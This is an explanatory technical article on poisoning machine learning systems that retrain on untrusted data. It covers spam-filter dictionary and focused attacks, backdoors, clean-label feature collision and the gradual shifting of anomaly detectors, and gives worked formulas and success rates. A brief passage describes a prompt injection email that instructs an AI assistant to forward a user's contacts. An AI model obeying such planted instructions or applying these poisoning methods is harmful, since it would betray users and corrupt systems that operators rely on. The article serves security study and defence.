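# Data poisoning of machine learning systems that are retrained on data from untrusted sources

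## What data poisoning is and how a retrained system takes it in

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or changing training data so that a machine learning model trained on it makes the errors an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't have to alter the model directly, and can attack wherever people other than the operator supply some of the training data. The idea comes from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for internet worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

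A spam filter is a simple classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a few categories, here spam and legitimate mail (called "ham"). The operator collects a training set of example messages, each labeled "spam" or "ham", and a learning algorithm looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on them. Spam that the filter lets through is a false negative, and a legitimate message that it blocks is a false positive.

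All this assumes that the training examples and the future inputs come from the same distribution, an assumption that *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) puts at the centre of the security problem. Otherwise, a filter with a low error rate on last month's mail may not have a low error rate on tomorrow's. Mail changes, so operators retrain the filter by running the learning algorithm again on some or all of the old and new data. Retraining keeps the filter current, but it also gives outsiders a regular chance to contribute to the training set.

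### One week in the life of a spam filter

*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) describes an organisation that uses SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter, to filter mail for many users, and retrains it about once a week on all the mail they receive. One round of retraining works roughly as follows.

1. Mail arrives. Anyone with a user's address can put a message into the week's intake, and can choose its text, the number of copies and the day. This is the widest opening.
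2. The current filter marks each message as spam, ham or unsure. An outsider who can observe the verdict learns something about the filter and can adjust the next message.
3. Each message acquires a training label. A member of staff may read it and decide, a user may press a "report spam" button, or the operator may simply accept the filter's own verdict. Where user reports count, an attacker with an account can supply labels as well as messages.
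4. The operator selects what to train on. An outsider can influence this too, by writing messages that meet the selection rule.
5. The learning algorithm runs on the old and new examples together, and the new filter replaces the old one. No fresh outside data enters here, but whatever the operator admitted earlier now takes effect.

Barreno examines three rules for selecting training mail at step 4 and finds that none keeps attack mail out. An operator who trains on all mail includes the attacker's. An operator who trains only on hand-labelled mail still includes it, with the label "spam", because it is spam. If the operator trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker can probably write messages that the current filter gets wrong. Barreno doesn't expect users to remove the attack messages by eye either, since few people could tell which piece of spam will damage a filter. In his experiments,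 an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes unusable.

The system has another weakness if the filter itself produces the labels at step 3. A filter trained on some poisoned data mislabels part of the next week's mail, and those errors enter the next round of training without further work from the attacker.

Attackers have used such loops outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from Twitter users, and Microsoft took it down after less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam classifier. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service then misclassified that family. Vassilev and colleagues, who collect these cases, consider poisoning hard to mount in the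 real world because it requires control over the training process, but they note that the attackers in all these incidents relied on continuous updating. When an operator trains on whatever users send, ordinary users have some of that control.

### Evasion, honest mistakes and prompt injection

Evasion means altering an input to fool a model that is already trained. For example, a spammer might evade a filter by spelling "watch" as "w4tch", which leaves the filter itself unchanged. The spammer could instead poison the filter by spending three weeks sending harmless messages full of the words in an upcoming advertisement, so that next month's retrained filter lets the advertisement through as written.

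Accidental label noise can be hard to tell from poisoning because a single bad example may look identical in both cases. A user clearing an inbox in a hurry might add noise by reporting a newsletter they had signed up for as spam. It would be poisoning if a rival publisher had a hundred accounts report the same newsletter so that the filter would hide it from its subscribers. Honest mistakes have no common aim and often shift the model in different directions, whereas an attacker can choose every false example to do the most harm.

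Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which take their instructions as text. The attacker hides instructions in outside material that an application adds to its designer's prompt. For example, an email might include a line telling an AI assistant to forward the user's contacts. If the assistant obeys while summarising the inbox, the prompt injection has worked, but the model itself hasn't changed. If the assistant's provider later trains a new model on that email, and this makes the model misbehave on other people's mail as the sender intended, the email has also poisoned the training data.

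### Three axes for sorting attacks

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems by their influence, the security violation they cause, and their specificity. An attack is causative if the attacker affects the training data and exploratory if they only exploit a finished model. It violates integrity if it lets hostile input in, usually as a false negative, and availability if it makes the system useless to legitimate users, usually through false positives. Attacks range from targeted, aimed at a particular input, to indiscriminate, covering a broad class of inputs. The three properties are independent, so they give eight classes, though the paper treats each property as a spectrum. Its four spam examples each have a targeted and an indiscriminate form, so together they cover all eight classes.

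| Example | Class | What the attacker does | Targeted form | Indiscriminate form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spam foretold | Causative, integrity | Sends harmless mail that resembles future spam, so that the retrained filter passes the spam | One particular advertisement must get through | Any of many variants will do |
| The rogue filter | Causative, availability | Sends spam padded with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks legitimate mail | Blocks one expected message | Blocks much of the legitimate mail |
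| The shifty spammer | Exploratory, integrity | Disguises spam from the current filter | Disguises one chosen message | Tries many messages and uses whichever passes |
| The mistaken identity | Exploratory, availability | Sends spam under the victim's return address, so that bounces and angry replies bury real mail | Floods one chosen inbox | Floods any of several inboxes |

The spam foretold is the least obvious of these. In the paper's toy example, the attacker plans to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which reads like friendly advice and contains the same nine distinct words. A filter that looks only at which words occur treats the two as identical, so training on the advice as ham makes the filter more likely to let the pitch through. The attack fails if the operator does not retrain before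 the campaign starts, and it works less well if the pitch is full of words that already strongly indicate spam.

Poisoning corresponds to the causative half of the table. Evasion is only part of the exploratory half, since the mistaken identity disguises nothing.

Later work classifies poisoning attacks differently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides them into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use similar groups, but they equate indiscriminate damage with availability and treat targeted poisoning as an attack on integrity. Their scheme has no natural place for a targeted attack on availability, such as a company getting a competitor's bid sent to the customer's spam folder, which Barreno tried out. The older grid is worth keeping for that reason.

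### Backdoors and clean labels

A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. BadNets (2017), which Vassilev and colleagues identify as the first such attack, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Other researchers have since used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Testing on ordinary images is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger.

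In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters both the training data and the input they later want the system to misclassify. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attacks in the literature require control of both. Barreno and colleagues' earlier formal model in effect allowed for backdoors as causative attacks, though they may seem partly exploratory. In that model, a causative attacker influences both the training data and the inputs that the trained classifier must classify.

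The BadNets images carried wrong labels, so a person checking the training set might have noticed them. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct, so the most natural precaution, checking the labels and correcting the wrong ones, doesn't work. Such an attack is realistic in malware classification, where attackers can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method supply the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

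### What an attacker knows and controls

Barreno and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and often has partial or complete information about the training set. They acknowledge that this may overestimate the attacker, but prefer to err in that direction, as is common in security research. An attack is "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "black-box" if the attacker has little or none, and "gray-box" in between. White-box results are best read as worst cases. A black-box attacker can still collect similar data, train a substitute model, design the poison against it, and rely on the poison also working on the real target. Cinà and colleagues report that most black-box poisoning attacks work this way. They also state a requirement that earlier work had left implicit, which is that some attacks succeed only if the attacker knows in advance which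 inputs the model is meant to get wrong. For instance, an attacker who wants to block a rival's bid has to guess some of the words in it.

The basic measure of an attacker's control is the poison share, the fraction of training examples that come from the attacker. The poison count is the number of those examples. A model with a poison share of 100% probably couldn't learn anything useful, so most researchers study how small a share an attack needs to succeed.

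Attackers also face limits on what each example can contain. A common limit is that they choose the content but not the label, which is a fair assumption if careful people label the data by hand. Barreno imposed this limit on his own SpamBayes attacks. The attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, and every attack message entered training as spam. This limit gives very little protection against the rogue filter, because that attack relies on its messages being labelled as spam. Barreno and colleagues judge that letting the attacker plant ham-labelled messages too would add only a small advantage. Ham-labelled messages do make integrity attacks easier, but careful labelling may not prevent those attacks either, because a conscientious reader could well label the advice about watches as ham.

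### Data that keep changing

The weekly mail is an instance of a data stream: training examples that arrive in order over time, with no final, fixed set. Let x be an input, y its label, and P_t(x, y) their joint distribution at time t, that is, how often each combination of input and label occurs. Concept drift is a change in that distribution over time:

P_t(x, y) ≠ P_s(x, y) for some times s and t.

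A word that marked spam one year may be common in ordinary office mail the next. Systems are retrained to keep up with this kind of drift, and an attacker can take advantage of it. Operators of industrial plants, for example, often retrain their attack detectors on readings from the running plant because the normal signals change as it operates. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which the intruder imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is training, and the detector later misses the real attack.

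New data must be labeled, and carefully annotating every message is expensive. A weak label is one that the operator instead infers from a cheap, indirect signal, such as a rule, a click, a user report or another model's output. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner has some way of getting the true label, but many retrained systems do not.

To judge how exposed such a system is, one has to work out what each of three features adds to the danger. The first is retraining, compared with training once on a fixed set. The second is weak labels, when the attacker can influence the signal behind them. The third is uncontrolled sources, when the operator doesn't know who wrote the examples or whether they have changed since the last check.

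## How a small share of false examples changes a classifier

SpamBayes, the filter in the weekly retraining example, uses arithmetic that a reader can check by hand, so it is a good example of how 1% of the training mail can spoil a filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assume that the attacker can send messages that the victim will later use for training, which they call the contamination assumption. The attacker has little control over the headers, and every attack message is labeled "spam", both limits that Barreno also used. That label is correct, so the harm comes from what SpamBayes infers from it.

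### What the filter counts

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of those that contain the token w. The raw score is

P_S(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by N_H N_S shows that the score is the fraction of spam that contains w, divided by the sum of that fraction and the fraction of ham that contains w. A word found only in ham scores 0, a word found only in spam scores 1, and a word equally common in both scores 0.5.

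One or two sightings of a word are weak evidence, so the filter then smooths the score towards a prior value x:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))] x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))] P_S(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word w, and s sets the strength of the prior. The prior has less influence as N(w) increases.

To judge a new message E, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling independent tests:

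I(E) = (1 + H(E) − S(E)) / 2, with H(E) = 1 − χ²_2n(−2 Σ log f(w))

The sum runs over the n chosen tokens, χ²_2n is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and S(E) is the same expression as H(E) with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). The result lies between 0 and 1. By default, the filter labels a message ham if the result is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

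A person labels the whole message, but SpamBayes applies that label to each word separately. If an attacker pads an advertisement with "invoice" and "quarterly", the correct label "spam" raises the spam scores of both words.

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages, which makes a poison share of 1%.

| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it | P_S before | P_S after |
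|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, in the attack mail | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Common word, in the attack mail | 2,500 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Common word, left out of the attack mail | 2,500 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

For the rare word, the new score is 5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 5), or about 0.95. The word used to be evidence of legitimate mail and is now strong evidence of spam. The common word's score hardly changes because the attack adds only 101 appearances to the existing 3,000. Words that the attacker leaves out score slightly lower, since the total number of spam messages has grown and the number containing those words has not.

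A word's score is easier to change when the word is rare in the training data. An attacker needs five messages to bring the rare word to the neutral score of 0.5, but would need 4,000 for the common word. Smoothing doesn't help much, because it guards against small samples and the attacker enlarges the sample. With a prior of 0.5 and s set to 1 for illustration, the attack still raises the rare word's smoothed score from 0.08 to 0.95. Ordinary mail contains many words that are rare in any one training set, such as product names, technical terms and unusual verbs, and the filter gives priority to tokens with extreme scores when it classifies a message.

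### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows only what language the victim's mail is written in can send messages containing every word in that language. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 92,189 messages and is built around Enron's published email. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, added attack messages with empty headers, and measured how the filter classified legitimate mail it hadn't seen.

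Nelson and colleagues compared three word lists. One was the Aspell English dictionary, with 98,568 words. Another held the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The third simulated an ideal attack that includes every possible word. With 101 attack messages in the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. It did more damage than the Aspell list because it included slang and common misspellings. The ideal attack soon made the filter classify all legitimate mail as spam. The attack had little effect on how the filter treated spam, but Nelson and colleagues argue that a spammer could still gain from it, because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail will turn the filter off or search the spam folder by hand, and will see the advertisements either way.

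The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages were much longer than ordinary ones. The study reports that when attack messages made up 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole clean training set, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. By those figures, an ordinary message had roughly 290 tokens, compared with 90,000 in a Usenet attack message. An attacker who supplied 1% of the messages therefore supplied about three-quarters of all the tokens in the training data.

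Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that SpamBayes counts the messages that contain a token, while POPFile, another filter of the time, counts every occurrence. An attacker therefore gains nothing against SpamBayes by repeating a word, but a message long enough to include the whole dictionary can add one to every word's count. In *interesting paper* (2008), a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from one message. A limit near the length of an ordinary message would force an attacker to spread the Usenet list over about 300 times as many messages. Mason also thought it might be worth adopting RONI, the study's method of screening out harmful training messages.

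### The focused attack

Limiting the length of emails would be less effective against an attacker who wants to block one particular message, because the attack emails don't have to be longer than that message. For example, a contractor who wants to block a rival's bid sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival companies, their products and their employees, and perhaps the standard phrases of a bid. After the filter is retrained on this spam, the real bid looks like spam to the filter.

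Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and used a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated imperfect knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could remove the target from the inbox 90% of the time. In another test, the attacker guessed half the words, and 100 attack messages caused the filter to misclassify the target 32% of the time.

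These results rest on few targets, and the attacker's share of the mail was larger than in the dictionary attack. The 300 messages equal 6% of the original inbox, though the paper gives 16%. Partial guessing works because, as the table shows, spam scores rise a lot for words in the attack mail and fall very little for words outside it, so a few correct guesses can outweigh many misses.

### Why retraining had looked like a cure

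Two years earlier, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) had reviewed the published attacks on Bayesian filters, which combine word probabilities as SpamBayes does. Graham-Cumming noticed that opinion followed commercial interest, with companies that sold other kinds of filter claiming that poisoning worked and makers of Bayesian filters denying it. He concluded that the attacks were real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

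*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) used 500,000 messages labelled by volunteers on the Hotmail email service. Lowd and Meek added words typical of legitimate mail to spam and counted how many it took to get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker with no feedback from the filter needed 150 words or fewer, and one who could send test messages needed about 30. Random dictionary words made the mail look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Frequent retraining was effective against the attacks, especially when Lowd and Meek duplicated the newest examples to give them more weight, though they call this result preliminary. Graham-Cumming reports that retraining still worked when the retraining data included poisoned messages.

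The two findings are compatible because the attackers want different things. Lowd and Meek's spammer wants an advertisement to get through, which is evasion. If the spammer adds "meeting" to every advertisement and users report them as spam, the retrained filter raises the spam score of "meeting" and the disguise stops working. But "meeting" also appears in real mail, which now looks a little more suspicious to the filter. The dictionary attacker wants this side effect, so the retraining that stops the spammer carries out the dictionary attack. The spammer also adds at most a few hundred words per message, while the dictionary attacker adds 90,000.

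Graham-Cumming's review included one study of lost legitimate mail. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. Its precision, the percentage of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The later SpamBayes results were similar, as Mason pointed out in 2008, but he added that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks since the 2004 study. That is one experienced observer's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that the laboratory result describes ordinary spam.

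Graham-Cumming also tried a weaker attack of his own. He sent a filter one-word spam messages, each containing a different random string of eight letters, so that every real spam word would make up a smaller share of all the spam. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 advertisements delivered, because each message only slightly reduced the evidence against all spam. The dictionary attack needs far fewer messages because each one directly changes the scores of tens of thousands of words.

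### Two problems, one inside the other

SpamBayes is a special case of a more general problem. In any poisoning attack, the attacker chooses some training data, and the learner then finds the model that fits the combined data best. The attacker's choice has to anticipate the learner's response. Let D be the clean training data, D_p the poisoned examples, and θ the numbers that define the model. The attacker solves

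maximise L(V, θ*) over all permitted D_p,

where θ* minimises ℒ(D ∪ D_p, θ) over θ.

The inner line is ordinary training, where ℒ is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data. The outer line is the attack, where L is the loss on V, a set of clean examples that the attacker uses as a stand-in for the model's future inputs. "Permitted" refers to the attacker's limits, such as a maximum number of poisoned examples or a rule that every label must look right. Researchers call this a bilevel, or two-level, optimisation problem. This version treats the training data as a single set, but an attacker facing a data stream can also choose when each example arrives.

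Training SpamBayes only involves counting, so Nelson and colleagues could work out the best attack by argument. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message containing it, so adding a word never weakens the attack. At one extreme, an attacker who knows nothing about the next message should include every word (the dictionary attack). At the other, an attacker who knows the message exactly needs to include only the words in it (the focused attack).

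For most learners, it is much harder to predict how a change to the poison will affect the trained model. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gave the first clear solution for such a case. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that keeps as wide a margin as it can from the examples on either side. Only examples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary determine where the boundary goes.

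The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the label of the other, and then moves it to where it does the most harm. Biggio and colleagues measure the harm by the hinge loss on the validation set V, which penalises examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it:

L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

Here x_c is the poisoned example, f is the decision function of the machine trained with it, and each validation example x_k has a label y_k of +1 or −1. Retraining the machine for every possible position of x_c would be slow, so the attacker moves x_c in small steps. If no training example changes its role in fixing the boundary, a small step shifts the boundary smoothly, and the attacker can calculate the shift from the conditions for an optimal boundary. The attacker uses this to find the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves x_c that way, updates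 the machine and repeats until the gain is negligible. A poor starting point can stall the attack, because an example that loses its influence on the boundary gives no direction to follow.

Biggio and colleagues tested poisoning on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using classifiers that told 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. Each classifier was trained on 100 images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the false label alone did. The poisoned images were visibly altered. For example, a 7 labeled "1" had a straighter lower stroke, which made it look more like a 1. Adding more poisoned images raised the error further, but the results varied considerably between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets.

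The poison share is again about 1%, or one image in about 100, but this attacker has far more knowledge and control than the dictionary attacker. They know the learning algorithm and the training data, and they choose the label. The authors call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, and they note that the attacker may not control the label when trusted people do the labelling, as with a spam filter that relies on its users. The attacker may also struggle to turn the calculated example into a real object. Any set of pixel values is an image, but the numbers that describe an email may not correspond to any email that anyone could write.

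The inner problem takes much more computation for deep neural networks, which have many layers and far more adjustable numbers. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues reduced this computation by tracing the effect of a poisoned example backwards through the steps of training. Even so, Cinà and colleagues considered it an open question in 2022 whether an attacker could ruin a deep network's general accuracy under practical conditions. The clean-label attacks they reviewed that ruined general accuracy required the attacker to alter a large part of the training set.

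### How a correctly labelled example can mislead

An attacker who wants to cause one specific mistake can sometimes avoid the two-level problem. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called feature collision, which exploits the two stages of an image classifier. The early layers, together called the feature extractor, turn the pixels into a list of numbers that describe the image. The last layer then decides the class based on where those numbers fall relative to a boundary.

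Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to call a certain photograph of a fish a dog. That photograph is the target t, and the attacker doesn't alter it. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, the base b, and looks for a poisoned image p that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

over all images x, where φ is the feature extractor. The second term keeps the picture close to the original dog, so a person will label it "dog", and β sets how much that matters. The first term brings its features close to those of the fish. To the last layer, the image is a fish-like object with the label "dog". Training moves the boundary to put that object on the dog side, and because the target has nearly the same features, it ends up there too.

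Shafahi and colleagues first tested a network with a fixed, already trained feature extractor, retraining only the last layer on 900 dogs and 900 fish plus a single poisoned image. In 1,099 trials, each targeting a different test image, the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the attack. The attack always succeeded partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, which allowed it to fit every image, including the poisoned one. The researchers warn that 100% success isn't generally possible.

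When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poisoned image failed. The early layers adjusted until the network represented the poisoned dog as a dog again, and it still classified the target correctly. To prevent this, the researchers blended a copy of the target at 30% opacity into 50 different base images before optimising them. The network then had trouble separating the target from all 50 at once, and the attack worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the base images were dogs. The attack worked better on unusual targets, with a success rate of 70% for the aeroplanes that the network recognised least confidently, compared with 53% for aeroplanes chosen at random.

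An operator who keeps a public feature extractor and regularly retrains only the last layer is therefore more exposed to this attack than one who retrains the whole network. Public extractors also give the attacker the knowledge the method requires. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its parameters but has not seen the training data.

### How well the attacks carry over

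The attack is weaker when the attacker doesn't have the right extractor. Two networks can represent the same image differently, so an image that collides with the target in one may be far from it in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) treats this mismatch as the main obstacle and designs the poison against several networks at once, in the hope that it will also work on an unknown one. Cinà and colleagues consider plain feature collision impractical for an attacker who doesn't know the details of the extractor, and they think designing against several networks only partly solves the problem. They favor later clean-label methods that return to the two-level formulation. One of these, MetaPoison, simulates part of the training, and another, by Geiping and colleagues, chooses poisons that push the model's parameters in the direction the attacker wants.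 Both can work on networks trained from scratch, though Cinà and colleagues still want more evidence on attacks with limited knowledge.

Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, found that most black-box attacks depend on a substitute model. Qiu also questioned whether the SpamBayes attacks would work on other text classifiers. Nelson and colleagues had expected them to work on filters with similar learning algorithms, such as BogoFilter and the Bayesian part of SpamAssassin, though the effects might vary.

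Qiu lists the SpamBayes attacks as white-box, which seems too strict for the dictionary version. The attacker needs to know the language of the mail and roughly how the filter learns, but doesn't need to see the training set or choose a label. This attack requires the least knowledge of those described here, but it works against a particularly simple learner and its messages are conspicuously long. Feature collision produces much less suspicious examples, but only if the attacker has a good copy of the victim's feature extractor.

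## How far an attacker can shift a model that forgets old data

The attacks on SpamBayes and on image classifiers take effect in one round of training. A system that keeps retraining also lets an attacker proceed in small steps. The current model classifies each step as harmless, and retraining on it shifts the model enough to accept the next. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how far such steps can shift one of the simplest detectors that adapt to new data.

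### A detector with a moving centre

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm at anything else. The one in this analysis treats each input, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It keeps a centre c, the mean of n training points, and a fixed radius r, and it accepts a new point x as normal if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r.

The detector trains on the points it accepts and discards the others, so in effect it gives each accepted point the pseudo-label "normal". Network traffic changes with the time of day and with the software in use, so the centre has to move. A simple way to forget old data is to give each new point a weight of 1/n:

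c_new = c + (x − c)/n.

Every update shrinks the weight of all earlier points by a factor of 1 − 1/n, and n therefore acts as the memory window.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a hostile input A that now lies outside the radius. They can send data to the detector but can't change what it has already stored. Kloft and Laskov also assume the attacker always knows where the centre is. They consider this realistic because anyone who can eavesdrop on the same server sees roughly the traffic the detector trains on.

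Let a be the direction from the original centre to A, as a vector of length 1. The detector ignores anything further away than r, so every useful attack point has the form x = c + b, where b is no longer than r. Accepting that point moves the centre by b/n. The movement towards A is (b · a)/n, which is largest when b = ra. The best attack point is therefore

x = c + ra,

which lies exactly on the boundary, in the direction of A, and moves the centre by r/n. The boundary moves with the centre, so the attacker can place the next point r/n further out. This is a greedy attack, since it takes the largest possible step each time, and for this detector it is also the best plan over the whole sequence.

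### Why forgetting makes the attack cheap

If i attack points arrive in a row, the centre of the forgetful detector moves by r i/n. A detector that keeps all its data responds less and less, because the i-th attack point has a weight of only 1/(n + i). The total shift is then

r [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r ln(1 + i/n).

If n = 1,000, an attacker who wants a shift of 10r needs 10,000 points against the detector with a fixed window, and at least 1,000 × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 22 million, against the detector that keeps all its data.

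Nelson and Joseph found the logarithmic result in 2006, and it looked reassuring. Kloft and Laskov consider it of little practical use because a detector that remembers everything can hardly adapt. Legitimate changes in traffic have to outweigh the same mass of old data that an attacker does. A larger fixed window is a compromise. Doubling its size n halves the attacker's speed, but the attacker still progresses linearly.

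Changing which old point is dropped doesn't help much either. Dropping one at random gives the same average speed of r/n. A strict sliding window, which drops the oldest point, is worse because that point lies behind the moving centre. Removing it pushes the centre further forward, and the speed settles at about 2r/n. At that speed, the attacker in the example above would need roughly 5,200 points.

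A more promising rule is to drop the stored point nearest to the new one, because an attack point then replaces a similar point and should shift the mean very little. Kloft and Laskov tested this rule on artificial data with a window of 100 points, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The shift still grew linearly, slowly in two dimensions but faster than r/n in the highest, because even the nearest neighbour is far away in a space with many dimensions. Using a rough volume argument, they estimate the typical distance as n^(−1/d) times r, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 points, that is 0.1r in two dimensions and about 0.95r in a hundred.

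### When honest data keep arriving

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. In Kloft and Laskov's second case, the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of them. The rest are honest points whose mean is the original centre, and the detector accepts all of them.

Suppose the centre has already moved a distance d towards A. With probability ν the next point is the attacker's and moves the centre forward by r/n. With probability 1 − ν it is honest, and on average it moves the centre back by d/n. The expected change is

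[νr − (1 − ν)d]/n,

which is zero when

d = r ν/(1 − ν).

The centre approaches this distance and on average stays there. At a poison share of 5%, the distance is about 0.053r. With a window of 1,000, the average shift reaches 94% of this limit after 3,000 new points, 150 of them the attacker's, and continuing the attack for another year adds almost nothing. The limit doesn't depend on n, so a shorter memory only gets the attacker there sooner.

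Rearranging the formula gives the share that an attacker needs. The table compares this share with the number of points the attacker needs when they supply all the new points, again starting from 1,000 honest points.

| Shift wanted | Attack points, all data kept | Attack points, window of 1,000 | Poison share needed in a mixed stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
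| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 10r | 22 million | 10,000 | 91% |

Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the logarithmic one, because patience no longer helps the attacker. (A reader who checks the later journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012), will find one inequality there the wrong way round. The attack fails when the shift it needs is larger than the limit.)

The guaranteed limit applies only to the average shift, though. The centre also moves randomly as individual points arrive, and it moves more when the window is short. At a poison share of 5%, the paper's variance bound allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024r for a window of 1,000. For a window of 100 it allows up to 0.075r, which is more than the average shift. An attacker could wait for a random fluctuation that moves the centre far enough. The claim that an attack fails "even with infinite effort"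 is therefore reliable only when the window is long.

### When the detector starts rejecting honest points

The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point is also too favourable to the defender. As the centre moves towards A, honest points on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so it no longer trains on the points that would have pulled the centre back the most.

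A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose honest values lie evenly between −r and r, and the centre has moved from 0 to d. The detector now rejects honest values below d − r. Averaged over all honest arrivals, the pull back falls from d/n to

d(2r − d)/(4rn).

For small shifts, this pull is only about half as strong as the earlier one, so at a poison share of 5% the centre settles near 0.11r, about twice as far as before. The pull is strongest at d = r and weakens beyond it, so if the attacker supplies more than 20% of the stream, the centre never settles. Once it is 2r away, the detector accepts no honest data and trains only on the attacker's. If the detector had kept accepting every honest value, a 20% poison share would have moved the centre by only 0.25r.

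Kloft and Laskov's third case adds a safeguard against this. The operator monitors the false alarm rate, the fraction of honest points that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a cap α, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector. Provided the honest data are symmetric along the attack direction, the expected shift is then at most

r [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this comes to 0.058r, close to the 0.053r of the simpler model. The cap stops the attack before the loss of honest points can speed it up.

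To use the cap, the operator has to measure the false alarm rate reliably. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example, for 24 hours, and estimating the rate before training on the data. But the operator can't tell from a rejection alone whether the request was harmless, so in practice they also need a trusted set of requests to test the detector on. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov used 500 requests they knew to be harmless.

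### What the limits mean for real web attacks

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 kinds of attack from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. The attacks lay close to normal traffic, only 0.058r to 0.179r outside the boundary.

Remembering everything gives hardly any protection at such short distances. In the top row of the table, the two kinds of memory differ by 17 points, because the logarithm is almost a straight line near zero. The gap is enormous at 10r, but none of these attacks needed a shift anywhere near that large. When the attacker controlled the whole stream and the detector dropped nearest neighbours from a window of 250, every attack succeeded by replacing at most 35% of the window.

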